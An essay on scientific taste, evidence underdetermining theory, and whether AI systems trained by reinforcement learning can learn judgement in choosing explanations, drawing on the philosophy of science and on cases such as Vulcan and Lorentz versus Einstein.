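# Scientific taste in choosing explanations, and whether AI can supply it

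## What scientific taste means and why AI raises the question

Scientific taste is judgement about which explanations are good, beyond how well they fit the present data, and which problems, hypotheses and experiments are worth the effort. Scientists need it because they have to choose while the evidence is still incomplete. Evidence seldom rules out all but one explanation, and no laboratory has time to test every idea.

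AI has made scientific taste a matter of dispute. Many people expect AI to advance fastest where a machine can check the answer, as in programming, where a test can show within seconds whether code works. In two 2026 interviews, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputed the idea that science belongs in the same class because scientists can run experiments. The interviews were *Terence Tao*, a March conversation with the mathematician, and an April episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast with Michael Nielsen, a physicist and early contributor to quantum computing. Patel argued that an experiment does not check a theory the way a test checks a program, because infinitely many theories are compatible with any given experiment. In his view, scientists settle on one using a mixture of judgement and rules of thumb that they cannot fully state. If he is right, an AI system could master everything a machine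 can check and still lack something that science depends on.

### Acceptance, pursuit and experiment

"Taste" covers at least three different jobs, and much confusion comes from running them together.

One is deciding which explanation to accept as true or as the best available. In the 1990s some physicists noticed that the Pioneer space probes were not quite where they should have been. As Nielsen told Patel, one could take this as a sign that general relativity was wrong and a new theory of gravity was coming. The accepted explanation today is that the probes radiated slightly more heat in one direction than in the other, which pushed them slightly towards the Sun. Before anyone had worked out the effect of the heat, physicists looking at the tracking data had to judge which kind of explanation to believe. Nielsen thinks nearly all such anomalies turn out to have mundane explanations, but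 he knows of no way to tell in advance which ones won't.

Scientists also have to choose which hypotheses to pursue, that is, which to spend effort on, whether or not they believe them. In 1992 Nielsen was taking a course on quantum mechanics and asked the lecturer, Gerard Milburn, for something to read. Milburn gave him a stack of papers on quantum computing, which almost nobody was working on then. Nielsen says he was benefiting from Milburn's taste. The questions struck him as fundamental, and he thought he could make progress on them. One of the papers, by the physicist David Deutsch, proposed that a universal quantum computer could efficiently simulate any physical system. Nielsen doubts that everyone would accept Deutsch's case for this even now, but the open question was a good part of the attraction. Khosrowi's *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026) treats this kind of choice as a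 distinct role, agenda-setting, which a growing number of AI systems are meant to take over by forecasting discoveries and recommending questions to investigators.

Taste also matters in choosing experiments. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes an automated research loop for teaching a four-legged robot to navigate, in which the system has to decide what to try next. The researcher whose preferences guided the loop wanted it to choose the experiment that would best test the current best controller, rather than the more obvious choice, the one likely to score highest. The test was whether the controller was generalising (coping with situations it had not met) or overfitting (exploiting quirks of the situations it had). Interpreting results takes judgement too. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium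 that was supposed to carry light, and found none. Leading physicists took this to reveal something about the ether and went on believing in it.

Evidence about one of these jobs may not apply to another. An unlikely hypothesis can be worth a week's work if it is easy to test and would matter a lot if true, while a nearly certain one may not be worth any. In the survey behind *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists were asked to rate hypotheses separately for novelty, feasibility of testing and probability of being true.

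The AI literature and Patel's argument mostly concern different kinds of judgement. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares AI research proposals with papers that human researchers went on to publish, defines it as the judgement of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. Both definitions describe pursuit, whereas Patel's puzzle begins with acceptance, namely how astronomers could rightly have preferred one picture of the heavens to another before any observation settled the matter. A system's success at predicting which papers will be influential does not show that it would have chosen heat as the explanation rather than a change to the theory of gravity. Pursuit may itself involve separate abilities, since *IdeaTaste*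 found AI agents less deficient in finding the directions that a community works on than in turning them into concrete approaches.

### What a reward is

The systems in question are mostly language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text, one fragment at a time, from an enormous body of writing. Developers then usually train them further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a score called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

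The method that Tong and colleagues used shows the mechanics. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. Each answer *i* earns a reward *r*<sub>i</sub>, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the procedure converts the reward into an "advantage":

advantage of answer *i* = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose two answers out of eight are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model has nothing to learn from the comparison. This makes underdetermination, in which the available evidence fits more than one incompatible hypothesis, an engineering problem. If the reward is fit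 to the data, two rival theories that fit equally well get the same reward, and training cannot favour either.

For mathematics and programming, developers can base rewards on known answers, tests that run the code, or software that checks proofs. For vaguer qualities such as helpfulness, they collect people's choices between pairs of outputs, train a preference model to predict those choices, and use its predictions as the reward. Rewards can also come late. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, give the example of a Super Mario game, where a player must perform many actions before it becomes clear whether any of them helped. Researchers addressed this by rewarding artificial players for actions whose consequences the players could not yet predict well, a crude sort of curiosity, and the players learned many games without using the games' own scores. A reward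 can therefore be useful without measuring the final goal, as long as a computer can calculate it.

### The argument in steps

Patel uses the term "verification loop" for the cycle of proposing an idea, testing it and learning from the result. The numbered list below sets out his argument, which he made in conversation and over two interviews.

1. Evidence underdetermines theory: incompatible theories fit whatever evidence scientists have at a given time.
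2. Science nevertheless progresses faster than decisive tests arrive.
3. So something besides the evidence in hand guides scientists' choices.
4. To train an AI system to make such choices, its developers need a reward that scores them.
5. Nobody can yet write that guidance down as a reward.
6. So fast progress on checkable tasks is no assurance of equally fast progress in science at large.

Step 1 is a philosophical claim about the logical relation between evidence and theory, and it has weaker and stronger versions. Step 2 is an empirical claim based on the history of science. Step 3 is philosophical because it infers a cause from a gap, and the inference holds only if nothing else could fill that gap. Steps 4 and 5 are empirical claims about machine learning and could become outdated at any time.

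Step 2 is a weaker version of Patel's original claim. He first said that no experiment could separate special relativity from the rival interpretation of Hendrik Lorentz, who kept the ether. Nielsen thought this too strong and pointed to particle measurements from around 1940 that would have been a massive setback for Lorentz's view. Patel then said instead that physicists had adopted the better interpretation *before* experiments showed it to be preferable. This weaker claim is enough for the argument, because a reward that takes decades to arrive is too late for a training run. In June, Patel told the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson that the loop for a conceptual breakthrough could take a century.

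The wording of step 3 is too loose. "Something guides the choice" suggests a single faculty that good scientists share, and Nielsen objected even to Patel's word "process". Lorentz and Michelson were outstanding physicists who never accepted the new view, and no central authority or method overruled them. Perhaps individual judgement is not very reliable, and science advances because people with different hunches pursue different lines of research long enough for later evidence to decide between them. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) takes this view of human research, arguing that strong and diverse tastes let a community explore several directions in depth. It cites the years that Geoffrey Hinton spent on deep learning before it was widely recognised. Patel himself suggested starting different AI thinkers off with different biases and keeping all their research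 programmes alive. If this view is right, AI would need a range of different tastes, each held stubbornly, and that might be easier to build than a single reliable judge.

The steps about machine learning also have a gap. Developers rewarded helpfulness without defining it, by collecting examples of people preferring one answer to another. The same might work for taste. Krenn and Champion report that more than a hundred research group leaders helped to rate over four thousand AI-generated ideas for interest, and that they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. This supports step 5 as worded, but it does not rule out a model that predicts the ratings without explaining them. Language models have also already absorbed a great deal of scientists' writing, including their judgements. The argument needs a stronger premise, that no reward learned from past examples would be reliable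 for the choices that matter.

The main question is whether that premise is true, and Patel is not committed to it. He proposed to Nielsen that if the marks of a good theory are consistent across periods and disciplines, developers could build a bias toward them into AI systems, which "would maybe be enough". Nielsen answered that science gets stuck exactly where the old heuristics fail, because capable people have already applied them everywhere else. That seems right about revolutions such as quantum mechanics, but it is less persuasive about ordinary research, where the old heuristics still work and a machine that had learned them would be useful.

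Tao has a different doubt. Whether an idea proves fruitful depends on culture and on what other people later do with it. There is nothing special about base ten, for example, which is useful largely because everyone uses it. Nobody can grade an achievement in isolation from its past and future. Tao told Patel that reinforcement learning may therefore never be able to teach this kind of assessment as it teaches skill at more localised problems. But in the same conversation he wondered whether citations and conference mentions might be usable signs of fruitfulness, and Tong and colleagues have used citations to train a model to judge papers.

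### Cheap ideas and scarce evaluation

If AI only ran calculations, scientists could go on supplying the taste themselves. But Tao also said in the March interview that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, much as the internet made communication almost effortless. People can now produce thousands of candidate theories for one scientific problem, some good and many terrible, so the bottleneck moves to verifying them and working out which ones advance the subject and which are dead ends. Science's filters, chiefly peer review, developed when ideas arrived more slowly. Scientists can argue over a single paper and reach a consensus in a few years, but not when a thousand arrive every day. Tao gave no measurements, but he noted that many journals already report a flood of AI-generated submissions.

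"Evaluation" here includes both checking that a result is correct and judging that it is worth having, and in mathematics the two have since become more separate. In March Tao had a low estimate of what AI could do unaided, but by September he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal had signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which accepts that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. Software can check many such proofs but cannot judge which problems deserved the effort. In a post of 8 September, Tao (2026) called identifying a promising problem "the scarce and precious resource", partly because a rumour of someone's project can now set off a massive AI effort to solve the problem before the original research has reached its potential. This gives mathematicians a motive to keep good questions to themselves. *The mathematical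 sciences in an AI-enabled world* (2026), a report by the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences that Tao publicised, likewise counts identifying promising questions and assessing the reliability of AI output among the human work that will remain essential.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, has also changed his view. He now expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, largely because of results in mathematics, where an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of enquiry. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without that ability. That is fair, and the result shows how far AI can get on well-posed problems. But the Millennium problems were well posed, and known to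 be worth solving, because mathematicians had drawn up the list in 2000.

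## Why evidence alone does not single out one explanation

Suppose a scientist measures a quantity *y* at three values of *x* and gets the points (0,0), (1,1) and (2,4). The curve *y* = *x*² passes through all of them. So does

*y* = *x*² + *c*·*x*(*x*−1)(*x*−2)

for any number *c*, because the added term is zero when *x* is 0, 1 or 2. Each value of *c* gives a different curve, and every one of these curves fits the data perfectly. They disagree about the next measurement. At *x* = 3 the added term equals 6*c*, so the curves predict 9 + 6*c*, which is 9 if *c* is 0, 15 if *c* is 1, and could be any number at all for a suitable *c*.

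If the scientist now measures *y* at *x* = 3 and gets 9, only *y* = *x*² survives from this family. But the curves *y* = *x*² + *d*·*x*(*x*−1)(*x*−2)(*x*−3) all fit the four points, and at *x* = 4 they predict 16 + 24*d*. Each new measurement rules out infinitely many curves but leaves infinitely many others. Curves that nearly agree at one point can also differ widely at another. In the first family, the curve with *c* = 0.001 predicts 9.006 at *x* = 3, too close to 9 for a rough instrument to distinguish, but at *x* = 100 it gives about 10,970 where *y* = *x*² gives 10,000.

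Most people would still bet on 9 at *x* = 3, but fit cannot be their reason, since all the curves fit the three points equally well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford warns that scientists testing a fundamental hypothesis are rarely fitting curves to points, so nothing about science follows directly from the mathematics. Rival curves are easy to generate from a formula, whereas a serious rival to a scientific theory may take decades to find. Scientists also usually know what their points measure. If *x* is time and *y* is the distance a dropped stone has fallen, in suitable units, then mechanics already gives a squared relation and nothing supports the curve with *c* = 1. This still leaves open how scientists came to accept the mechanics.

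### Refuting a bundle of assumptions

Philosophers distinguish two forms of underdetermination. The holist form concerns what to give up when a prediction fails. Its classic statement is by the French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, who observed that a hypothesis yields a prediction only with the help of other assumptions, about the instruments, the surroundings and the rest of physics. In logical form, where H is the hypothesis, the As are the other assumptions and O is the predicted observation:

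- If H and A₁ and A₂ … and Aₙ are all true, then O.
- O did not happen.
- So at least one of H, A₁, A₂ … Aₙ is false.

A failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but not which one. One of Duhem's examples is an experiment by Otto Wiener on polarised light. Franz Neumann had held that the vibrations in such light are parallel to a certain plane. Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a particular arrangement of beams should produce alternating light and dark bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But he had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré pointed out that a physicist could keep Neumann's hypothesis by taking potential energy as the measure instead. Duhem compared the physicist with a doctor, who has to infer the seat of an illness from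 the state of the whole body, rather than with a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each wheel.

*Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, by the philosopher Dana Tulodziecki, describes two cases in which nineteenth-century astronomers faced this choice. In the first, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers could have blamed the theory, but Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently blamed the assumption that no further planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where such a planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune. In the second, the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun was shifting at a rate that Newton's theory could not account for. In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same remedy and proposed a small planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. Observers reported several sightings, but Vulcan does not exist. Einstein's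 general theory of relativity, in which the Sun's mass curves space and time, later explained Mercury's orbit.

The two cases count against the idea that experienced judgement will find the faulty assumption. The same astronomer proposed an unseen planet both times, and if anything he had better grounds the second time, because the method had already succeeded once. Duhem thought that scientists' "good sense" eventually settles such matters, but scientists using good sense in 1859 would surely have favoured Vulcan. Mercury's case was shown to be different only after a long search of the sky and then a new theory.

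In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's holism from physics to everything anyone believes, including mathematics and logic. He argued that any statement could be "held true come what may" by someone willing to make drastic enough changes to their other beliefs. Someone who expects to see brick houses on Elm Street and sees none could give up the belief that there are any, or could decide that this is a different street or that they are hallucinating. In choosing among such revisions, people prefer to disturb their other beliefs as little as possible and to keep the whole system simple. Quine regarded both preferences as pragmatic.

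Quine's critics replied that he had shown only that a stubborn person can hold on to a theory whatever the evidence. Larry Laudan's main point in *Demystifying Underdetermination* was that a response can be logically possible without being reasonable. Deductive logic allows someone to keep believing in Vulcan forever by supposing it is smaller and darker after every failed search, but ordinary principles of scientific reasoning do not. Laudan also objected to the dire conclusions others had drawn from the thesis, including the claim that a theory's success reflects little more than the talent and resources of its advocates.

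The objection works against the cruder uses of holism. It is less decisive against Quine, who counted the principles of reasoning among the beliefs a person might revise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each proposed revision is likely to look rational by the standards that come with it. Still, working scientists take most of those standards for granted, which usually leaves only a few reasonable responses to a failed prediction. In Mercury's case there were at least two, so scientists still had to choose.

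### Rivals that share their evidence

The other form, contrastive underdetermination, arises when rival theories fit the evidence equally well, like the curves through the three points, even if no prediction has failed. Duhem saw this problem too. Physicists had treated the speed of light in water as a decisive test, because Newton's theory that light consists of projectiles implied that light should travel faster in water than in air, while the wave theory implied the opposite. Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water. Duhem argued that even if this result had refuted the projectile theory outright, it would not have proved the wave theory, because nobody could show that light must be one or the other. He was right to leave room for a third possibility, since twentieth-century physics settled on an account of light that differs from both Newton's theory and the nineteenth-century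 wave theory.

Such ties may be temporary or permanent. In a temporary tie, the rival explanations make different predictions that nobody has tested yet. Tulodziecki describes Newtonian physics with Vulcan and general relativity without it as empirically equivalent until 1919, when Arthur Eddington observed starlight bending around the Sun during an eclipse. Strictly, the two were equivalent only on the evidence available before then, because Newton's theory also implied that starlight would bend, but by a different angle.

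In a permanent tie, rival explanations predict the same result for every possible observation. Newton believed that the universe as a whole is at rest. His laws predict the same motions if the whole universe is drifting at a constant speed in some direction, so no experiment could reveal the drift. *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (Norton, 2003) describes special relativity and a suitably adjusted version of Lorentz's ether theory as another such pair.

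Some philosophers have claimed that every theory has a permanent rival, and they can prove it if any rival counts. For any theory T, one rival is the theory that everything observable happens just as T predicts, although T is false. The same method produces a rival to the belief that there is a table in the room, so it reveals no special weakness in science. Tulodziecki notes that the more general the method for producing rivals, the less the rivals threaten science in particular. Genuine scientific rivals do threaten it, but no method guarantees that they exist.

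The natural examples are also less troubling than they first appear. A Newtonian can stop making claims about the speed of the universe as a whole and lose nothing. John Norton thinks this is typical. He argues that if a proof that two theories agree on everything observable fits in a journal article, the theories must be so alike in structure that they may be one theory in two formulations. That seems a good reason to doubt that permanent ties are common, and most philosophers of science do doubt it. But the argument for taste does not need permanent ties, because a scientist choosing what to work on this year cannot wait eighty years for a tie to end.

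### How ties break

Laudan and Jarrett Leplin gave the best-known reply to the claim that evidence cannot separate such rivals. In 1991, they pointed out that what scientists can observe changes as instruments improve, and that the background assumptions used to derive predictions change too. Two theories that agree on everything observable today may disagree on something observable later. A defender of underdetermination can answer that some rival will always fit the evidence as well as the accepted theory does, even if it is a different rival each time, but this is a prediction about science that nobody has proved.

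They also argued that two theories can have exactly the same observable consequences and still differ in how well the evidence supports them. Evidence can fit a theory without supporting it. If someone drinks coffee for several days and recovers from a cold, the recovery is what the theory that coffee cures colds predicts, but it is no evidence for the theory, because colds clear up anyway. Norton gives the example of a geology in which God created the world in 4004 BC with the fossils already in place. The fossil record fits this theory as well as it fits an ancient Earth. But nothing in the fossils favors 4004 BC over 8008 BC, whereas detailed analysis of the record supports the dates of standard geology.

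Evidence can also support a hypothesis indirectly. Suppose a broad theory T implies two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, and experiments strongly support H₂. That support raises confidence in T, and therefore in H₁, though the experiments did not test H₁. Laudan and Leplin's example is Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid. It supported statistical mechanics, the wider programme to which atomic theory belonged, and so it supported atomic theory, even though atomic theory itself did not imply it. A rival to H₁ that makes the same predictions but belongs to no such programme does not gain this indirect support.

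Samir Okasha objected that this reasoning relies on incompatible principles. Suppose that evidence for a claim supports any theory that implies the claim, and that whatever supports a theory supports everything the theory implies. Then the sighting of Neptune supports the theory "Neptune exists and coffee cures colds", and therefore supports the claim that coffee cures colds, which is absurd. Evidence for one part of a theory raises confidence in another part only if the parts are connected, and joining two claims with "and" does not connect them. In the atomic case the parts were connected, so I think the example still works even though the general rule fails.

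Evidence can therefore narrow the choice of explanation more than the curve example suggests. Norton cites randomised trials. Because chance decides who gets the treatment, a difference between the groups is evidence that the treatment caused it, and is not evidence for any of the usual rival causes. He also cites physicists of the 1910s who started from assumptions they already had good reason to hold and *deduced* from measurements of heat radiation that energy changes in jumps. Many of their colleagues disliked the conclusion, but the evidence, combined with those assumptions, prevailed over taste.

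### The best of a bad lot

All of this concerns rivals that somebody has thought of. Kyle Stanford's own argument, from 2006, is about rivals that nobody has thought of yet. Each time one theory of motion gave way to the next, from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to the physics of today, the evidence available under the older theory had also supported its successor, but nobody had conceived of that successor. Stanford infers that there are probably unconceived alternatives to today's best theories that present evidence supports equally well.

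Philip Kitcher, like many philosophers, asked critics to produce a rival theory before expecting anyone to lose confidence in the accepted one. The demand is fair when the critic offers only a bare possibility, such as a deceiving demon. It is less satisfactory as a reply to Stanford, who offers a record of scientists failing to think of the rivals that later replaced their theories. Several philosophers dispute how far that record applies to the present. Others reply that a theory's replacement need not discredit all of it, so scientists can go on believing the parts responsible for its explanations. This reply weakens Stanford's challenge, but a physicist in 1850 would have struggled to say which parts of Newton's theory would survive.

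Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), turned the same worry against inference to the best explanation, the rule that one should believe whichever available hypothesis best explains the evidence. The rule can compare only hypotheses that people have put forward, and the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". To go from "better than its rivals" to "probably true", one must already believe that the truth is probably somewhere among the candidates. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this:

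probability that the best candidate is true = probability that the truth is among the candidates × probability that the best candidate is true if the truth is among them

A scientist might be 80 per cent confident that one hypothesis is right, assuming that the right one is among those being considered. If there is only an even chance that this assumption is true, the probability that the hypothesis is right is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The scientist should then think the best explanation available is more likely false than true.

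Van Fraassen considered the claim that people have a natural gift for hitting on the right range of hypotheses, which would make the first factor large, but he did not see where such a gift could come from. Evolution selects for what helped ancestors survive, and that gives no assurance of success with theories about quarks. A better reply, and roughly what defenders of taste have in mind, is that the gift need not be inborn, because scientists learn from experience what sort of hypothesis tends to succeed in their field. Experience can also mislead them. Le Verrier correctly explained the irregularities in Uranus's orbit by an unseen planet, then wrongly explained Mercury's the same way.

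A more practical response is to enlarge the lot. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?*, Spelda and Stritecky propose training machine learning models on the available evidence to generate further phenomena compatible with it. Scientists would use these phenomena to see which possibilities human habits of thought had left out of their theories. Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge that a person would still have to combine the phenomena into a theory, that there is more than one way to do so, and that the choice of model affects what it generates. If AI systems can now supply candidate theories by the thousand, as Tao said, the lot may grow much faster than this method would have allowed. That could raise the first factor in the arithmetic, but it makes the second harder to judge, because there are more candidates to choose between.

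### From underdetermination to taste

Patel's inference that something besides the evidence guides scientists closely resembles what Norton calls the "gap argument". People who make this argument claim that no body of evidence can fix the content of a theory, although scientists agree about the content of mature theories. They then fill the gap between the evidence and the agreement with the factor they favour. Sociologists of science have used interests and politics, while Patel uses taste. The premise supports either equally well, so it cannot show that taste fills the gap.

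*Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube* looks instead at the choices scientists actually make. Martin Carrier argues that when two theories have the same empirical consequences and scientists prefer one, their preference reveals values beyond fit with the evidence. This method is more promising than inferring what drives the choice from the fact that the evidence doesn't settle it. But it would show only that scientists *use* such values, and they might have managed without them. A scientist facing a tie might do at least four other things.

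The scientist could suspend judgement. An astronomer in 1880 did not have to believe either in Vulcan or in a failure of Newton's theory. Van Fraassen makes this a general policy. He thinks it is enough to accept that a theory is right about what can be observed, and to leave open whether its account of the unobservable is true. This works well for Newton's drifting universe, where the rival theories agree about every observation. It works less well for the curves, which disagree at *x* = 3, because someone who suspends judgement there can't make a prediction.

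When explanations are temporarily tied, it is often right to wait for more evidence, though some decisions can't wait. Someone also has to decide where to look for the evidence and then collect it. Eddington's measurement of how much the sun bends starlight was worth making because a theory predicted a particular angle.

A third possibility is to rely on prior probabilities, meaning the degrees of belief that a scientist has before seeing the new evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating them. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E,

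P(H₁ | E) ÷ P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) ÷ P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) ÷ P(E | H₂)]

where P(H₁ | E) is the probability of H₁ given E. If both hypotheses imply E, the last bracket equals 1 and the odds do not change. Someone who thought *c* = 0 nine times as probable as *c* = 1 before seeing the three points should think so afterwards. The prior breaks the tie, and the question becomes where the nine came from. It may have come from older evidence, such as knowing that the points describe a falling stone. Norton takes this view of simplicity, which he regards as a blunt stand-in for facts already known about the case. The number may also have come from a formula that penalises complicated hypotheses, or from a feeling that *c* = 1 is ugly. Only in the last case has the scientist relied on anything like the tacit judgement that Patel describes.

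Finally, one can choose an explanation for convenience. The curve *y* = *x*² is easier to calculate with, and an engineer may use it for that reason until it fails. Van Fraassen thinks that simplicity and similar virtues give reasons of this kind, to use a theory whether or not one believes it. Quine would have rejected this distinction between reasons for use and reasons for belief, since he held that responding to evidence means revising beliefs by pragmatic principles. But one can accept van Fraassen's view without giving up any scientific practice, so choosing a theory does not by itself show that one believes it.

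For underdetermination to make taste necessary, then, the argument needs further premises:

1. At least two serious hypotheses remain level after scientists have counted all the evidence, including indirect support and background knowledge.
2. Scientists have to choose between them before better evidence arrives.
3. The choice matters enough that picking at random, or for convenience, would cost something.
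4. No explicit rule, such as a formula for prior probabilities, would choose as well as informed judgement does.

Whether the argument needs the fourth premise depends on what taste means. If taste is any judgement beyond fit to present data, a scientist who adopts a formula for priors has already used it, and the premise is unnecessary. If taste is judgement that nobody can fully state, the premise is essential, and it is the one that progress in AI is most likely to undermine. None of the four premises follows from the logic of evidence, and each may be true in one field and false in another. Even when all four hold, taste may not decide between serious rivals, since each tends to have attractive features of its own. Tulodziecki makes this point about the virtues for which scientists prefer theories. One theory may explain more while the other makes bolder predictions, leaving them tied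 on their virtues as well as on the evidence.

The second premise is much easier to satisfy for action than for belief. A laboratory with one telescope and a month to use it has to choose where to point it, but nobody has to believe a theory by the end of the month. Van Fraassen borrows William James's example of a mountain walker who must either jump a crevasse or spend the night in the cold, either of which will probably kill her. She jumps, but it would be absurd to infer that she thought she would probably get across. He argues that scientists who stake their careers on a theory are in a similar position. They may hope only to contribute to progress, perhaps by finding out where the theory fails, and nobody thinks Newton wasted his life because his theory turned out to be false.

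However, the separation is not complete. The walker had two options, but a scientist may have fifty, and choosing sensibly among them requires some estimate of their chances. If *p* is the probability that a search will succeed, *V* the value of success and *C* the cost of searching, the search is worth making, considered on its own, when *p* × *V* is greater than *C*. Looking for Vulcan could pass that test with *p* at one in ten, because a new planet would have been a great discovery and a telescope was already available. So scientists need rough probabilities to decide what to pursue, and they must use judgement when the evidence does not supply them.

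Scientists can pursue a hypothesis because they find it more satisfying than its rivals, but to accept it as true for that reason, they must also assume that more satisfying hypotheses are more often true. Underdetermination does not support this assumption. If anything, it makes the assumption harder to test, because scientists most need taste when the evidence cannot yet show whether the hypothesis they prefer is true.

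## How scientists chose before the evidence was decisive

Studying old disputes partly avoids this difficulty, because much of the evidence that the participants lacked is now available. Patel's two main examples of scientists choosing a theory before the evidence was decisive are the choices of Einstein over Lorentz and Copernicus over Ptolemy. Historians have studied both episodes in detail, and their findings only partly support him.

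### Lorentz and Einstein

The Earth travels round the Sun at about one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. If light is a vibration in a stationary ether, that motion should produce an "ether wind" in the laboratory. Michelson's apparatus split a beam of light, sent the halves out and back along two arms at right angles, and recombined them. For arms of length L₀ moving through the ether at speed v, with c the speed of light, the round trips take

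- along the motion: (2L₀/c) ÷ (1 − v²/c²)
- across the motion: (2L₀/c) ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

The first time is slightly longer, so turning the apparatus should shift the pattern of light and dark bands that the recombined beams make. Michelson first looked for the shift in 1881. Other physicists pointed out problems with the experiment, so he repeated it with Morley in 1887 and again found no ether wind.

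George FitzGerald and Lorentz each proposed that a body moving through the ether shrinks along its direction of motion:

L = L₀√(1 − v²/c²)

Putting this shorter length into the first expression makes the two times equal. At its orbital speed, the Earth would be only about 6 centimetres shorter in the direction of travel.

Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, contains the same formula, but with a different interpretation. For Lorentz, L₀ was the rod's true length, at rest in the ether, and L was the length it shrank to because motion through the ether altered the forces holding it together. For Einstein, L₀ is the length that an observer moving with the rod measures, and L is the length that an observer measures as the rod goes past. These lengths differ without anything squeezing the rod, because measuring a moving rod requires marking the positions of both ends at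 the same moment, and observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous.

In *Reassessing Lorentz's theory for the electrodynamics of moving bodies*, the historian of physics Michel Janssen says historians have thoroughly demolished the myth that the 1887 Michelson-Morley experiment abolished the ether and Einstein drew the conclusion. Einstein later said he was not sure he had even known of the result in 1905. Physicists also did not at first see Lorentz's and Einstein's theories as rivals. In 1906 Max Planck spoke of a single Lorentz-Einstein view. Its competitor was Max Abraham's theory of the electron, and experimenters were trying to decide between the two by measuring the mass of fast electrons.

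Nielsen's evidence that experiments could separate Lorentz from Einstein concerned muons, unstable particles that cosmic rays produce high in the atmosphere. A muon at rest lasts 2.2 microseconds on average. At 0.995 of the speed of light it would travel, on average,

0.995 × 300,000 km/s × 0.0000022 s ≈ 0.66 km

In special relativity, a clock moving at speed v runs slow by a factor of 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. This factor is about 10 for muons moving at about 0.995c, so they should travel about 6.6 km on average before decaying. About 37 per cent of the muons that start 6.6 km up should reach the ground, compared with about 1 in 22,000 if their time did not slow. Measurements around 1940 agreed with relativity.

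Whether this would have hurt Lorentz depends on the version of his theory. Before 1905 he used "local time" as a mathematical aid, and his proofs mostly concerned experiments with light. That theory did not cover muon decay. Later, under Einstein's influence, he accepted that local time is what moving clocks show. He also came to accept that measurements on every kind of matter would conform to Einstein's theory (Norton, 2025, *Common Origin Inferences and the Material Theory of Induction*). On that assumption, any process in a moving body slows by the same factor, whatever force drives it. Lorentz's completed theory therefore also predicts 6.6 km.

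In 1938 Herbert Ives and G. R. Stilwell detected the slowing of time in light from fast-moving atoms. Physics textbooks present the experiment as confirming special relativity, but Ives took it as proof of the ether theory of Lorentz and Joseph Larmor, according to Lalli's *Confirming Special Relativity in Spite of Himself*. Both theories use the Lorentz transformation, the set of equations that converts one observer's measurements into another's. The physicist Tom Roberts notes that the Ives–Stilwell experiment, Michelson and Morley's, and a 1932 experiment by Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike together fix this transformation to within about 0.1 per cent.

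So Patel's original claim was right about the completed theory, and he gave it up too easily. *The Non-Equivalence of Einstein and Lorentz* (2019) argues that the two are not the same theory in different words, because the ether has a real role in Lorentz's. But that dispute is about what the theories mean, and counting muons could not settle it.

Lorentz maintained to the end of his life that the choice between his theory and Einstein's was a matter of taste. Janssen accepts that the two theories make the same predictions but thinks he has a decisive argument against Lorentz. Moving rods of every material shrink by the same factor, and moving clocks of every construction slow by the same factor. Lorentz had to assume that the laws for different forces all happened to share the symmetry that produces this behaviour. In Einstein's theory, they share it because it is a symmetry of space and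 time, in which all the forces operate. Janssen calls this a common-origin inference. Norton illustrates it with a city where every light goes out at once. Anyone would infer a power failure, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if everybody had switched off their lights at the same moment.

Norton considers Einstein's case one of the strongest inferences of this type in science. He adds that Lorentz's theory requires a true state of rest that, by Lorentz's own account, no measurement could identify. But the same kind of reasoning has often failed. Eighteenth-century chemists explained why metals resemble one another by supposing that they all contained a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. Newton thought that sunlight and the light of a kitchen fire should have the same cause, though sunlight comes from nuclear fusion and firelight from burning. Norton thinks such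 an inference is only as good as the background facts that support it. The inference to phlogiston failed because chemists wrongly assumed that a compound inherits the properties of its ingredients. Table salt, for example, is nothing like sodium or chlorine.

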